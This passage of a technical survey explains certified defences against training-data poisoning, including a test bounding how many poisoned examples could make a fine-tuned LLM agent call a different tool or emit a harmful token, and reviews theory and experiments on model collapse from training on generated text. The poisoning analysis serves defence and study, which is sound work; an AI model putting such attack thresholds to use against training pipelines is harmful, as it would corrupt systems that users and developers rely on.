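Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example to train several models in a controlled way.

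*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to make a given prediction correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models need as little data as possible to learn.

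### Certificates for generated text

A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so a certificate for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the third. There are also too many possible texts to treat each as a separate answer. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapt the voting method to this setting in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*.

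In their basic version, all the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, and then vote on the next. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any of its tokens. With fewer poisoned examples than that, the first token cannot change, so the models vote on the second token after the same first token as before. The same reasoning applies to each later token.

Ghitu and Wicker call this guarantee *stability*. It is often stricter than necessary, because even a harmless change of wording breaks it. They therefore define *validity* as a guarantee that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful token or phrase. In the vote of 700 to 300, about 200 poisoned examples could make the runner-up win. A harmful token with no votes would need about 350, because it starts 700 votes behind the leader instead of 400.

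Voting on every token is slow. Each model can instead write a whole phrase and vote once, but the models may then word the same answer differently and split the vote. Ghitu and Wicker also consider conversations in which the attacker must sustain the harmful answer over several turns. The same poisoned examples must then change several votes, which allows stronger certificates.

In the largest test, an AI agent chose among 150 software tools. The agent consisted of 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a different 100 of the 50,000 training examples. For the median request, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the agent call another tool. Fine-tuning raised the share of requests for which the agent chose the right tool from 40 to 67 per cent. A response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because a single graphics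 processor ran the models one after another. Running all 500 in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the amount of computation.

The guarantees for longer text were weaker. In another test, the researchers trained models on human preferences between pairs of answers, with the data split into 20 parts. The best voting method could certify that about the first eight tokens would stay the same against one poisoned example, but only about one token against nine. Validity, the guarantee against producing a given harmful answer, covered more tokens. Without the conversation method, it held for an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example, and for eight or nine tokens against nine poisoned examples.

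Even a unanimous vote of 500 models can withstand at most about 250 insertions. With 100 examples per model, the method can therefore certify protection against at most about one poisoned example in 200. This may be enough for fine-tuning, where a pretrained model can learn a task from 100 examples. A developer who wanted the same protection for pretraining would have to train each model from scratch on a tiny part of the corpus. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, all the models start from the same pretrained model, so a poisoned document in its pretraining data could influence every vote.

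A certificate also applies equally to right and wrong answers. It guarantees that a limited number of changes to the training data would not alter the output, but that data may already contain errors. If a hallucination appears in most parts of the training data, most of the models may learn it and vote for it.

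## Proofs about generators trained on their own outputs

In the results so far, the false examples come from outside, and the generator cannot affect how many there are. But when a developer trains a model on text that includes output from its earlier versions, the learner's own mistakes become the noise. Racca and colleagues proved that in the generation game, the uniform guarantee still holds under this feedback, but some countable collections lose the non-uniform guarantee. Results from statistical theory, which measures how large the error is, seem to conflict. Some show permanent damage from any fixed share of synthetic data, while others show full recovery even when nearly all new data is synthetic.

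### The replay game

In the replay game, the adversary shows the generator a mix of strings from the target language K and the generator's past outputs, without saying which are replays. For generation in the limit, every string of K must eventually appear, but the adversary may hold a string back until the generator has output it.

With free insertion, where the adversary can invent false strings, the generator cannot be certain that any single example is valid. Under replay, the only false examples are the generator's own earlier outputs, so an example it has never output must be valid.

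A generator that tolerates any finite amount of noise does not necessarily tolerate replay. Its guarantee applies only if the noise stops, and under replay the noise can continue for as long as the generator makes mistakes.

The table shows which collections lose a guarantee that they have on clean data.

| Notion | Lost under replay | Lost under finite noise |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform generation | by no collection | by some countable collections |
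| Non-uniform generation | by some countable collections, but no finite ones | by some uncountable collections only |
| Generation in the limit | by some uncountable collections only | by some uncountable collections only |
| Naming a language in the limit | by some collections of four languages | by some collections of two languages |

### Why uniform generation survives

Suppose a generator for a collection needs d distinct examples when the data is clean. Racca and colleagues' generator repeats the first example until it has seen d distinct ones, then copies the clean-data generator. The first example is valid because there is no earlier output to replay. Repeating it gives the adversary nothing false to replay, so all d examples are valid. Every later output is therefore valid too, and replaying it adds no false data.

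For the pair of even and odd languages, d is 3. If the stream begins 2, 4, 7, the generator outputs 2 after each of the first two examples and 9 after the third. The 2s are not new strings, but outputs before the success time do not count. The generator needs no more examples than it would on clean data.

A generator that ignored every example matching an earlier output would fail. The adversary could show one valid string and then replay each output in turn. If the outputs were all different, the number of distinct examples would exceed d, but the generator would have learned only from the first.

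### A countable collection that loses the non-uniform guarantee

When the number of examples may depend on the target, the generator cannot determine how many to wait for. Racca and colleagues use this to show that every generator fails on one countable collection of languages. The collection contains the language of all positive integers and, for each positive integer n, the language of all integers up to and including n.

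Suppose that a generator needs five distinct examples when the target is the positive whole numbers.

1. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and from then on replays each output as the next example.
2. If the target is the positive whole numbers, every output must now be a new positive number, such as 6, 7 or 8.
3. The same stream also fits the language that contains 1 to 5, 0 and the negative integers. Its first five examples are valid, and all the others are replays.
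4. Each replay adds a distinct example, so the total eventually passes the number that the generator needs for this other language. The outputs must then belong to both languages.
5. The two languages share only the numbers from 1 to 5, which have all appeared. The generator therefore breaks its guarantee for at least one of them.

The argument works in the same way if the generator needs a million examples instead of five.

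Finite noise could not have this effect on a countable collection. Here the generator may produce false strings forever, and each one counts as a further example, so the data set grows without gaining information.

Generation in the limit is still possible for this collection because the adversary must eventually show every element of the target. If the target contains 0 and the negative integers, 0 has to appear. A generator that has only counted upwards has never output 0, so this example must come from the target, which rules out the positive integers.

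### The Witness Protection algorithm

Racca and colleagues extend this idea to every countable collection with an algorithm called Witness Protection. It modifies Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, in which a language is critical if it fits the examples and is contained in every earlier language that fits them. At step t, Witness Protection works as follows.

1. It trusts an example only if the example was not among its own outputs when it arrived.
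2. Among the first t languages on the list, it keeps as candidates those that contain every trusted example.
3. For each pair of candidates, it looks for the smallest string that belongs to the later language but not to the earlier one, and that it has never output. This string is a *witness*, and the algorithm withholds it.
4. It takes the last critical candidate, where "critical" now disregards strings that it has already output. It outputs a new string from this language that is not a witness.

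Suppose a language L comes before K on the list and lacks some string of K that the generator has not yet output. The algorithm does not output the smallest such string while L remains a candidate. The adversary must eventually show this string because it belongs to K. The algorithm then treats the string as genuine data and permanently discards L.

If there is no such string, the generator has already output everything in K that L lacks, so L does not prevent K from being critical. Only finitely many languages come before K, so K is critical from some point on. After that, the last critical language contains nothing outside K except past outputs. The algorithm never repeats an output while it has candidates, so its outputs are valid.

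For example, suppose the first language is the even numbers and the second, which is the target, is the odd numbers plus 2 and 4. The adversary shows 2, the generator outputs 4, and the adversary replays 4. The generator then outputs 6, which is wrong, and the adversary can replay that too. This may continue with 8, 10 and so on, but the algorithm does not output 1, because it reserves 1 as the witness that separates the two languages. When 1 appears, the algorithm discards the even language and outputs 3.

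Like the original algorithm, Witness Protection can run on membership queries alone.

### A collection that fails after one replayed string

For uncountable collections, a generator cannot always withhold strings. Bai and colleagues' collection of rising and falling languages relied on the marker 0, and inserting a single 0 defeated every generator. Replay does not have this effect, because if a generator never outputs 0, any 0 in the stream must be valid. Racca and colleagues therefore designed a collection in which the generator cannot avoid producing markers.

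The strings are the integers and rows of one or more stars. One language consists of all the rows of stars. Every other language contains the rows of up to b stars, for some number b, along with some integers, and is either rising or falling. A rising language contains b and every integer above some point. A falling language contains every integer below b but not b itself. Either kind may contain any other integers.

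On clean data, the generator can eventually work out b from the longest row of stars, and it then checks whether b itself appears. With replay, the adversary first shows a row of one star, then two, then three, and so on. The target may be the language that contains only rows of stars, so the generator must eventually output a new row, such as a row of seven stars. The adversary then shows all the rows up to seven stars, followed by the number 6.

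If the seven stars are a replay, b is 6, and the generator can infer from 6 that the target is rising. It must then eventually output a large new number. If the seven stars are valid, b is 7, and the generator learns nothing from 6, because 6 lies below 7 and all falling languages contain it. The adversary skips the large number that the generator outputs, shows 5, and continues upwards until the generator has to output another large number.

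By repeating this forever, the adversary shows every integer below 7 but not 7 or any of the skipped numbers. The resulting stream is for a falling language, and the generator has made infinitely many mistakes. The adversary replays one string, the row of seven stars, and even that string is valid for this target. The generator fails because it has to allow for a replay.

### Generators that must name a language

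Replay is a greater threat to proper generators, which name a language from the collection at each step. In this setting, the adversary may show any string from any language the generator has named. Racca and colleagues compare this to releasing a model that others can use to produce unlimited text.

Their example has four languages. Two contain 0 and all the negative integers, and one of these also contains 1 while the other contains 2. The other two contain 0 and all the positive integers, and one of these also contains −1 while the other contains −2. The adversary first shows 0, which fits all four. Suppose the generator names the language of negative integers that contains 1. The adversary may then show −1 and −2, followed by all the positive integers. This stream fits either language of positive integers, with the negative number missing from that language as a replay. A safe answer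 would have to lie inside both, but no language in the collection contains only 0 and positive integers. The argument is the same whichever language the generator names first.

Replay is still weaker than free insertion here. If one example may be false, no proper generator can succeed on the two languages "all numbers but 1" and "all numbers but 2". Under replay, a generator can keep naming "all numbers but 2" until a 2 appears. The 2 must be valid because the generator has never named a language that contains it, so the generator can switch to "all numbers but 1".

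### Cleaning, watermarks and output filters

Racca and colleagues relate their algorithms to what developers already do. Discarding possible replays resembles data cleaning, and a watermark would help a developer recognise the text to discard. Repeating the first example and withholding witnesses are forms of output filtering. Taken literally, withholding witnesses would mean preventing a model from ever producing certain texts, so that any copies found in a later crawl must have come from elsewhere. Such filters may make outputs less varied, and how replay affects variety is an open question.

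The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Replay consists of exact copies, but people paraphrase and edit model outputs or mix them with their own writing. Other models also contribute text. A paraphrased hallucination is not among the generator's earlier outputs, so Witness Protection would treat it as genuine data and permanently discard K. Nobody has yet analysed replay combined with freely inserted errors.

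The generator is also deterministic, so it can work out exactly what it has output before. The case of generators that make random choices is still open, unless those choices are fixed in advance. The adversary also picks the worst possible order, unlike ordinary data collection. Racca and colleagues suggest that random replay might remove the impossibility for proper generators.

### Replayed labels in prediction

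Replay also makes prediction harder. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) considers learners, such as content filters, that train partly on the decisions of their older versions. In each round, the learner commits to a rule. The adversary then shows a case with either its true label or the label that one of the learner's earlier rules gave it. An error counts as a mistake only if the adversary shows the true label.

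Suppose the cases are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the correct label is 1 from some cut-off upwards and 0 below it. On clean data, a learner can find the cut-off by repeated halving with about ten mistakes. With replay, the learner might first guess a cut-off of 500, see that 600 has the label 0, and move its guess to 800. It has now labelled 650 as both 1 and 0, and either could still be correct, so in every later round the adversary can show 650 with whichever label contradicts the learner's current rule. One of the two labels appears in at least half of these rounds, and if it is the correct one, the learner makes a mistake every time it appears.

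To avoid this trap, the learner can start by labelling everything 0 and change its rule only when it sees a 1 where all its earlier rules gave a 0, since such a label cannot be a replay. But the adversary can show 1,000, 999, 998 and so on, each with the label 1, and cause up to 1,000 mistakes instead of ten. Dmitriev and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the cases arrive at random, the expected number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

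For other classes of rules, their learner labels a case 1 only if every rule that fits the trusted 1s does too. This resembles the closure in the generation game, and the resulting rule may not belong to the class. A learner that must choose a rule from the class can make mistakes in a constant share of rounds forever, such as when the correct rule labels two separate intervals as 1.

### Averages of real and generated data

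Statistical theory measures how wrong an output is and how often a mistake recurs in the data, which the games do not. The simplest case is estimating an average. For example, a learner estimates the mean height of a population from a batch of measurements. In each later round, it receives a new batch, part of which comes from a model built on its latest estimate.

If all the new data is synthetic and the learner discards the old data, the learner's errors add up. After t rounds, the variance of the estimate is t times the variance of the first estimate. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proved that collapse always occurs in a simple statistical model of language trained solely on synthetic data. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, showed that collapse occurs in linear regression and in fitting a normal distribution unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the learner keeps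 old data.

If the learner keeps all its data, the damage is limited. The random error in batch t shifts the overall average by only 1/t of its size, so the variances add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which approaches π²/6, or about 1.64 times the variance after the first batch. The synthetic batches still make the estimate worse than it would be if the learner had stopped after the first batch.

New real data changes the outcome. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) calculates the variance exactly, assuming that a fixed share r of every new batch is real and that the learner cannot tell which part. If more than half of each batch is real, the variance falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, as it would on clean data. If less than half is real, it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t²ʳ. Cutting the variance to a tenth then takes about 100 times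 as many rounds when a quarter of the data is real, and 100,000 times as many when a tenth is real.

When nearly all new data is synthetic, Amin and colleagues give more weight to the first batch, which is entirely real, and get a lower variance than with an equal-weight average.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that a fitted normal distribution, in any number of dimensions, can converge to the true one even if the share of real data tends to zero. Each round has a fraction, the amount of new real data divided by the total amount of data so far, and the fitted distribution converges exactly when these fractions have an infinite sum over all rounds.

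With batches of equal size, the fraction in round t is roughly the real share of that batch divided by t. The sum is infinite if the real share stays constant, however small it is, or if it falls as 1/log t, which is still about 7 per cent in round one million. If the share falls as 1/√t, which is 0.1 per cent by that round, the sum is finite and a lasting error remains. The criterion describes only the eventual outcome, and with little real data, convergence can be too slow to matter in practice.

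### When a classifier keeps its first mistake

An average gives some weight to every real observation, even when most of the data is synthetic. *Empirical risk minimisation* chooses the classification rule with the fewest errors on the data, so a minority of real observations may have no effect on the choice. Amin and colleagues show that the classifier's error can then stop falling.

Suppose each round has n examples, and one rare kind of message makes up 1/n of all messages. If n is large, the first round has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no such message, and the learner may then guess its label wrong. If it does, later examples of this kind carry the wrong label with probability s, the synthetic share of the data, and the true label otherwise. If s is above one half, the wrong labels may outnumber the true ones forever, in which case the learner never corrects its mistake. This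 happens with probability 2s − 1, which is 50 per cent when three quarters of the data is synthetic.

With 1,000 examples per round, three quarters of them synthetic, the proof shows that an expected error of at least 0.006 per cent remains however many rounds are run. This guaranteed minimum is small, but the error falls on the rare cases.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, found a related loss that occurs before a model is fitted. When a dataset has thousands of variables, such as gene measurements, statisticians often select the most relevant ones first. If they select using generated labels, they may discard variables that matter, and a model fitted to the rest cannot recover the lost information even with clean labels.

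Amin and colleagues also give two learning algorithms whose error tends to zero for any synthetic share below 100 per cent. The simpler one occasionally releases a classifier that answers at random, which few developers would want to do, and learns only from the data collected in the round after each such release. If 90 per cent of those labels come from the random classifier, half of them are right by chance. Together with the 10 per cent that are true labels, this makes 55 per cent of all labels right. With enough data, the algorithm can therefore find the correct rule, but its error shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of rounds.

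The other algorithm uses the same idea as Witness Protection. If a label contradicts the previous model, it cannot have come from that model, so it must be true. The learner uses these contradictions to find where the model is wrong, and its error falls roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The algorithm must store a copy of the previous model and be given the synthetic share of the data.

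### Convergence for general models

Text generators are far more complicated than averages or cut-offs. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, therefore allow any model whose error on n clean samples is at most a constant times 1/nᵖ, for some positive number p. In each round, the learner receives new data, of which a fixed share r is real, adds it to everything it already has, and retrains. Wang and colleagues prove that the error after t rounds falls at least as fast as the slower of 1/tʳ and 1/tᵖ, apart from a logarithmic factor when r and p are equal.

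A simple calculation shows where r comes from. Suppose the learner reproduces its training data perfectly, and a share e of the data is false after t batches of equal size. The real part of the next batch is correct, so the batch has a false share of (1 − r)e. Adding it multiplies the overall false share by 1 − r/(t + 1). Over many rounds, the false share therefore falls in proportion to 1/tʳ. If 25 per cent of each batch is real, reducing the false share to a tenth of its current level takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

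The result agrees with the one for averages. An average has p = 1/2, so the real share slows learning only when it is below one half. The rates also match, because a variance that falls as 1/t²ʳ corresponds to a typical error that falls as 1/tʳ.

One of the assumptions that Wang and colleagues call mild is demanding. It requires the bound on clean-data error to hold with the same constant for a class of distributions that includes every mixture of its members. The learner must therefore learn a mixture of real and generated data just as well as it learns real data alone. The classifier that keeps its first mistake does not meet this requirement, because no single rule represents a mixture of right and wrong labels for the same message.

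Wang and colleagues show that if the real data has a constant bias, the model converges to the biased distribution. The model can still converge to the true distribution if the bias in the new data shrinks over time. Fresh human text therefore dilutes the model's own mistakes over time, but it does not remove errors that people keep making or that an attacker keeps adding at a steady rate.

### Repeated fitting without new real data

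If no new real data arrives, a learner can usually do no better than keep what it learned at the start. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study this case for *maximum likelihood estimation*, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The first batch contains n real samples. Each iteration adds n samples from the latest model and fits a new model to all the data so far, so after T batches only 1/T of the data is real.

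They prove that the parameters probably stay within a distance of order 1/√n of the true values, as long as n exceeds a fixed power of the logarithm of T. Increasing T from a thousand to a million iterations raises the required n by a factor of at most about 16. The proof resembles the calculation for averages. The synthetic batch added at iteration t shifts the parameters by a random amount of order 1/(t√n), and the squares of these shifts have a finite sum.

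The authors call this result "consistency", which here means that the error tends to zero as n grows. For a fixed n, more iterations do not improve the model.

The theorem requires the probabilities to change smoothly with the parameters. Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of distributions that lacks this property, fits real data very well, and may still fail after one synthetic batch. The real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Distributions in the family can also place some probability between 2 and 3, including in a spike that becomes extremely narrow as its weight grows.

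After the first fit, the model gives the distant interval a probability of order 1/n, so at least one of its n synthetic samples falls there with constant probability. If one does, the next fit places a heavy, narrow spike on that sample, because this greatly increases the sample's likelihood. Much of the distribution's mass then lies where there is no real data.

In another of Barzilai and Shamir's constructions, a single family eventually collapses for every n, and the number of iterations before collapse can grow arbitrarily slowly with n. They consider these examples artificial and argue that neural networks satisfy the conditions of the positive theorem at least approximately, especially with standard training techniques that keep the parameters small.

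### A fixed source of wrong examples

In all these models, the synthetic data comes from the learner's own latest version. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, instead mix real data with data from one fixed source whose labels follow a different rule. There is no feedback and only one round of training. They study linear regression, in which a learner predicts a number from d features, and show that with plenty of data the error is approximately

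σ²d/n + s²c².

Here n is the number of examples, σ² is the random noise in the labels, s is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared difference between the labels under the two rules. More data reduces the first term but not the second, because the fitted rule still ends up a fraction s of the way from the true rule to the synthetic one, which leaves an error of s²c².

According to the abstract, as little as 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause collapse. Collapse here means that more data eventually stops helping, and the error that remains may be tiny. At 1 per cent synthetic data, the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of c². If σ² and c² are equal and there are 1,000 features, it matches the ordinary error only at about ten million examples. At 10 per cent, the two match at 100,000 examples.

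Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem, because the best weight for them tends to zero as the amount of data grows. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that poor synthetic data often harms larger models more, although this can reverse when the model is very large relative to the data set.

Much depends on c², the quality of the synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, in one round of large-scale pretraining, rephrased web text caused no degradation but generated textbook-style text raised the loss.

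### Why the conclusions differ

The results are compatible because they answer different questions. The table compares their assumptions.

| Result | Real data after the first batch | Source of synthetic data | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzilai and Shamir | none | all versions so far | stays close to that of the first model if the fit is smooth |
| Amin and colleagues, averages | a fixed share | all versions so far | tends to zero, but slowly if most data is synthetic |
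| Amin and colleagues, rule with the fewest errors | a fixed share | all versions so far | may stop falling if most data is synthetic |
| Turgeman and Tirer | a fixed or slowly vanishing share | all versions so far | tends to zero |
| Wang and colleagues | a fixed share | all versions so far | tends to zero if the learner can learn mixtures |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | a fixed share, in one round only | one fixed source | stops falling at s²c² |

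New real data helps most when it also improves the source of the synthetic data. In the settings studied by Wang and colleagues and by Turgeman and Tirer, a better model produces better synthetic examples, which do less harm in the next round. In Dohmatob and colleagues' setting, the source never improves, so the same wrong rule produces the same share of the data however much the learner collects. A developer who trains on the output of an unchanging outside model is closer to this last case.

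The web contains the output of many models that train on one another, so training on some real data may not protect a model from collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives an example with three models that train only on one another's outputs and a fourth that trains on natural data and the output of one of them. The fourth model can collapse along with the others even if a large share of its data is natural. Small changes in which models learn from which can change the outcome.

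Real data may also fail to compensate for an error that the training method itself adds in every round. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Each version trains on a fixed share of real data and on samples from the previous version. One approximation in the method, called truncation, is enough to make successive versions drift from the true distribution.

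Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training adds an error b and that a share r of the data is real. Each new generator keeps a fraction 1 − r of the previous one's error and adds b, so the error approaches b/r. If b is 1 per cent and r is 10 per cent, the error approaches 10 per cent, ten times the error from a single round.

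## Experiments in which models are trained on model outputs

Experiments with real language models agree with the theory that models deteriorate over the generations if generated text replaces the original data, and much less if the original data stays in the training set. There is less evidence on false statements, which the noise models are about, because most researchers have measured something else.

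### Three outcomes called collapse

Researchers use "model collapse" for at least three outcomes:

- The outputs may lose variety, so that rare words, facts or kinds of sentence disappear.
- The average loss may get worse, which means that the model gives less probability to human-written test text. Researchers often report this as *perplexity*. A model with a perplexity of 34 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.
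- The model may make more false statements.

The theory's validity criterion measures only whether a model makes false statements. Density measures variety separately, and nothing in the generation game corresponds to average loss. A model has a low loss if it closely imitates human text, including the errors, and a high loss if it writes only true sentences but in an unusual style.

In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues call the experimental evidence fragmented because researchers measure collapse in different ways and lack standard tools.

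### Outputs that become more correct and less varied

Because validity is hard to judge in ordinary text, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) uses logic expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a computer can evaluate. Raman and Raman cite this experiment to argue for studying noisy examples.

Briesch and colleagues trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 expressions that evaluate to True. They sampled 10,000 expressions from it, trained a new model from scratch on those, and repeated this for 50 generations. They counted an output as correct if it evaluated to True.

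About a fifth of the first model's expressions were false. When each later model trained only on its predecessor's output, the share of true expressions rose to 100 per cent by generation 6. However, the number of distinct expressions fell to about 400 by generation 15 and below ten by generation 21, and from generation 39 the models produced only one. That expression is true, but repeating it would not count as success in the generation game.

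Fresh data slowed the loss of variety. In one design, each generation added a mixture of generated and fresh expressions to the dataset. Over 50 generations, the average difference between two outputs fell by about 36 per cent when none of the additions were fresh and by about 11 per cent when a quarter were.

The rise in correctness had little to do with the expressions being true, because when Briesch and colleagues started from only false expressions, the outputs became entirely false. They also ran five lineages of ten generations that started from an equal mixture of true and false expressions. One quickly moved to only true expressions, one quickly moved to only false ones, one drifted slowly towards true ones, and two stayed balanced. Recursive training seems to have reinforced whichever kind was more common. The sampling method, which favoured likely tokens, probably contributed.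 If ordinary text behaves in the same way, recursive training would remove rare errors and entrench common ones. However, the main results come from only one run per setting.

### Replacing the original text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, as they define it, the model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

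In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a pretrained 125-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the training data, and these continuations became the training data for the next generation of the model. When no original data was kept, later models did worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity. When a random 10 per cent of the original data was added in each generation, there was "only minor degradation". The conditions also differed in training length, with five epochs in the first and ten in the second.

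In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training in every condition. Le's models also generated text from an empty prompt, so no human text could enter through the prompts. Perplexity began at 47. The table gives the results for ten generations.

| Share of fresh human text | Perplexity on human text | Share of rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
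| none | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Rare words disappear largely by chance. If a sample leaves out a word, a model that only counts words cannot produce it again unless fresh text contains it. Le tested this explanation with models that predict each word from the two before it, trained on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*. A calculation from word frequencies alone predicted, to within three percentage points, the share of rare words the models kept.

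OPT-125m kept 59 per cent of rare words, not the 33 per cent this calculation predicts, probably because every generation started again from the same pretrained weights, which still held the lost words. But restarting may only slow the decline. *SIGMA* (2026) followed a lineage for 50 generations, each restarted from the same base model, and found that its outputs narrowed mildly but steadily.

Shumailov and colleagues' sample outputs contain false statements from the beginning, though the researchers did not count them. The model trained only on real articles wrote about an "18th century" church that dates from the late 19th century. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Across all the outputs, later models produced more text to which the original model assigns high probability, but also more text that it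 would almost never have produced.

### Adding to the original text

In these experiments, each generation's text replaced all or most of the earlier training data. Developers usually add to their data instead. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that the training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens in three versions. They compared replacing the data and adding to it on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories.

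The researchers trained models with 9 million to 126 million parameters from scratch. In each iteration, the latest model generated a new dataset as large as the original. The next model trained either on the new dataset alone or on all the datasets so far. The table shows the smallest model's loss (lower is better).

| Training data | Iteration 1 | Iteration 4 | Iteration 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated stories only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
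| Generated stories only, but as many as in the accumulated data | 1.82 | 2.18 | not tested |
| Original stories and all generated ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | not tested |

The larger models showed the same pattern. With replacement, the fourth model is trained on data that has passed through three earlier models, each of which added its own errors. With accumulation, a quarter of the fourth model's data is original, and another quarter comes from a model trained only on original data. New errors also make up a smaller part of the total each round, as in the theorems about averages. The middle row of the table shows that the amount of data does not explain the difference between replacement and accumulation.

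The loss may have fallen from 1.82 to 1.74 because of extra training rather than anything new in the generated stories, since the models made only one pass through their data and accumulation gave them more of it. In a test with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by iteration 4, but three passes over the original stories alone lowered it to 1.99. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

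Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that test error keeps getting notably worse. By this definition, accumulation prevents collapse in their language models. The outputs can still become less varied, however. When they trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved major differences between faces, but details such as glasses became rare.

The experiment cannot show what happens to false statements, because the stories are fiction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, so the "real" data is itself model output. Because this data stays fixed, it acts as an anchor, but it would also preserve any errors it contains.

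### Checking generated data before training

Another approach is to remove bad outputs before the next model trains on them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* on calculating the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task whose answers can be checked. They define collapse as the new model doing worse than the model that generated its data.

The generator had trained on 200,000 correct examples, and about 20 per cent of its answers were within 1 per cent of the correct value. A new model trained on ten million of its unchecked answers did worse than the generator, despite having 50 times as many examples. When a perfect checker removed the wrong answers before training, accuracy nearly doubled.

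The new model outperformed the generator once the checker rejected a little under half of the wrong answers, even though about two thirds of the remaining answers were wrong. Many of these wrong answers were close to correct, which makes the result less surprising. Two thirds of the generator's answers were within 2 per cent of the truth.

In their theoretical model, each example has one of two labels, and a new model with unlimited data learns the right rule if most of its training labels are right. Suppose 60 of every 100 generated labels are wrong. If a checker keeps all 40 right labels and half of the wrong ones, the new model trains on 40 right labels and 30 wrong ones, so it learns the right rule. Without a checker, it would learn the opposite rule.

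The generator's own confidence was a poor way to identify correct eigenvalues. When it produced 50 answers to each problem, at least one was right for 60 per cent of problems, but the answer it rated most likely was right for only 19 per cent.

For ordinary text, a good checker is harder to find. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to summarise news articles, had it summarise many more, and selected some of these summaries for further training. Selecting those closest to human-written summaries worked best, but a developer who has human summaries could train on them directly. Selecting by the generator's own confidence also produced a model that beat the generator. Selecting with a Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries than the generator, worked no better than choosing at random. Feng and colleagues scored summaries by how many words they shared with the human version, which is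 a poor measure of whether the summaries were true.

Filtering by confidence can also destroy variety. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's outputs to which the model assigned the highest probability, the lineage retained 5 per cent of its rare words, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. In the simple word models, a filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them but made perplexity worse, because it also kept the errors around them. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* does, however, give conditions under which filtering by confidence prevents collapse even without real data.

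### False statements passed from model to model

To match the theory most closely, an experimenter would plant known false statements in one model's outputs and count how many its successors repeat. None of the recursive-training experiments described here does this, but several measure something related.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 1B on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own continuations. They tested it on 100 questions in each of five school and general-knowledge subjects. Accuracy fell while the answers stayed well formed, and it fell earlier when the mixture contained more synthetic text. On one question about Indian religion, the model trained on 50 per cent synthetic text gave the right answer with 95 per cent probability in generation 2, but a wrong answer with 98 per cent probability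 in generation 11.

Inherited errors may not be the cause of this apparent growth in falsehood. Repeated fine-tuning on unrelated articles can itself make a model lose knowledge, and the experiment had no lineage trained on real text alone to measure that effect. Its three conditions used 25, 50 and 100 per cent synthetic text. When Keisha and colleagues used articles about world religions instead, accuracy on that subject fell by only 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general articles. The paper defines the synthetic share in opposite ways in its main text and its appendix.

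**Translation errors.** In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained large teacher models on 12 million to 48 million translated sentences for each of five language pairs. They then trained smaller student models on the teachers' translations, and baseline models of the same size as the students on the original translations.

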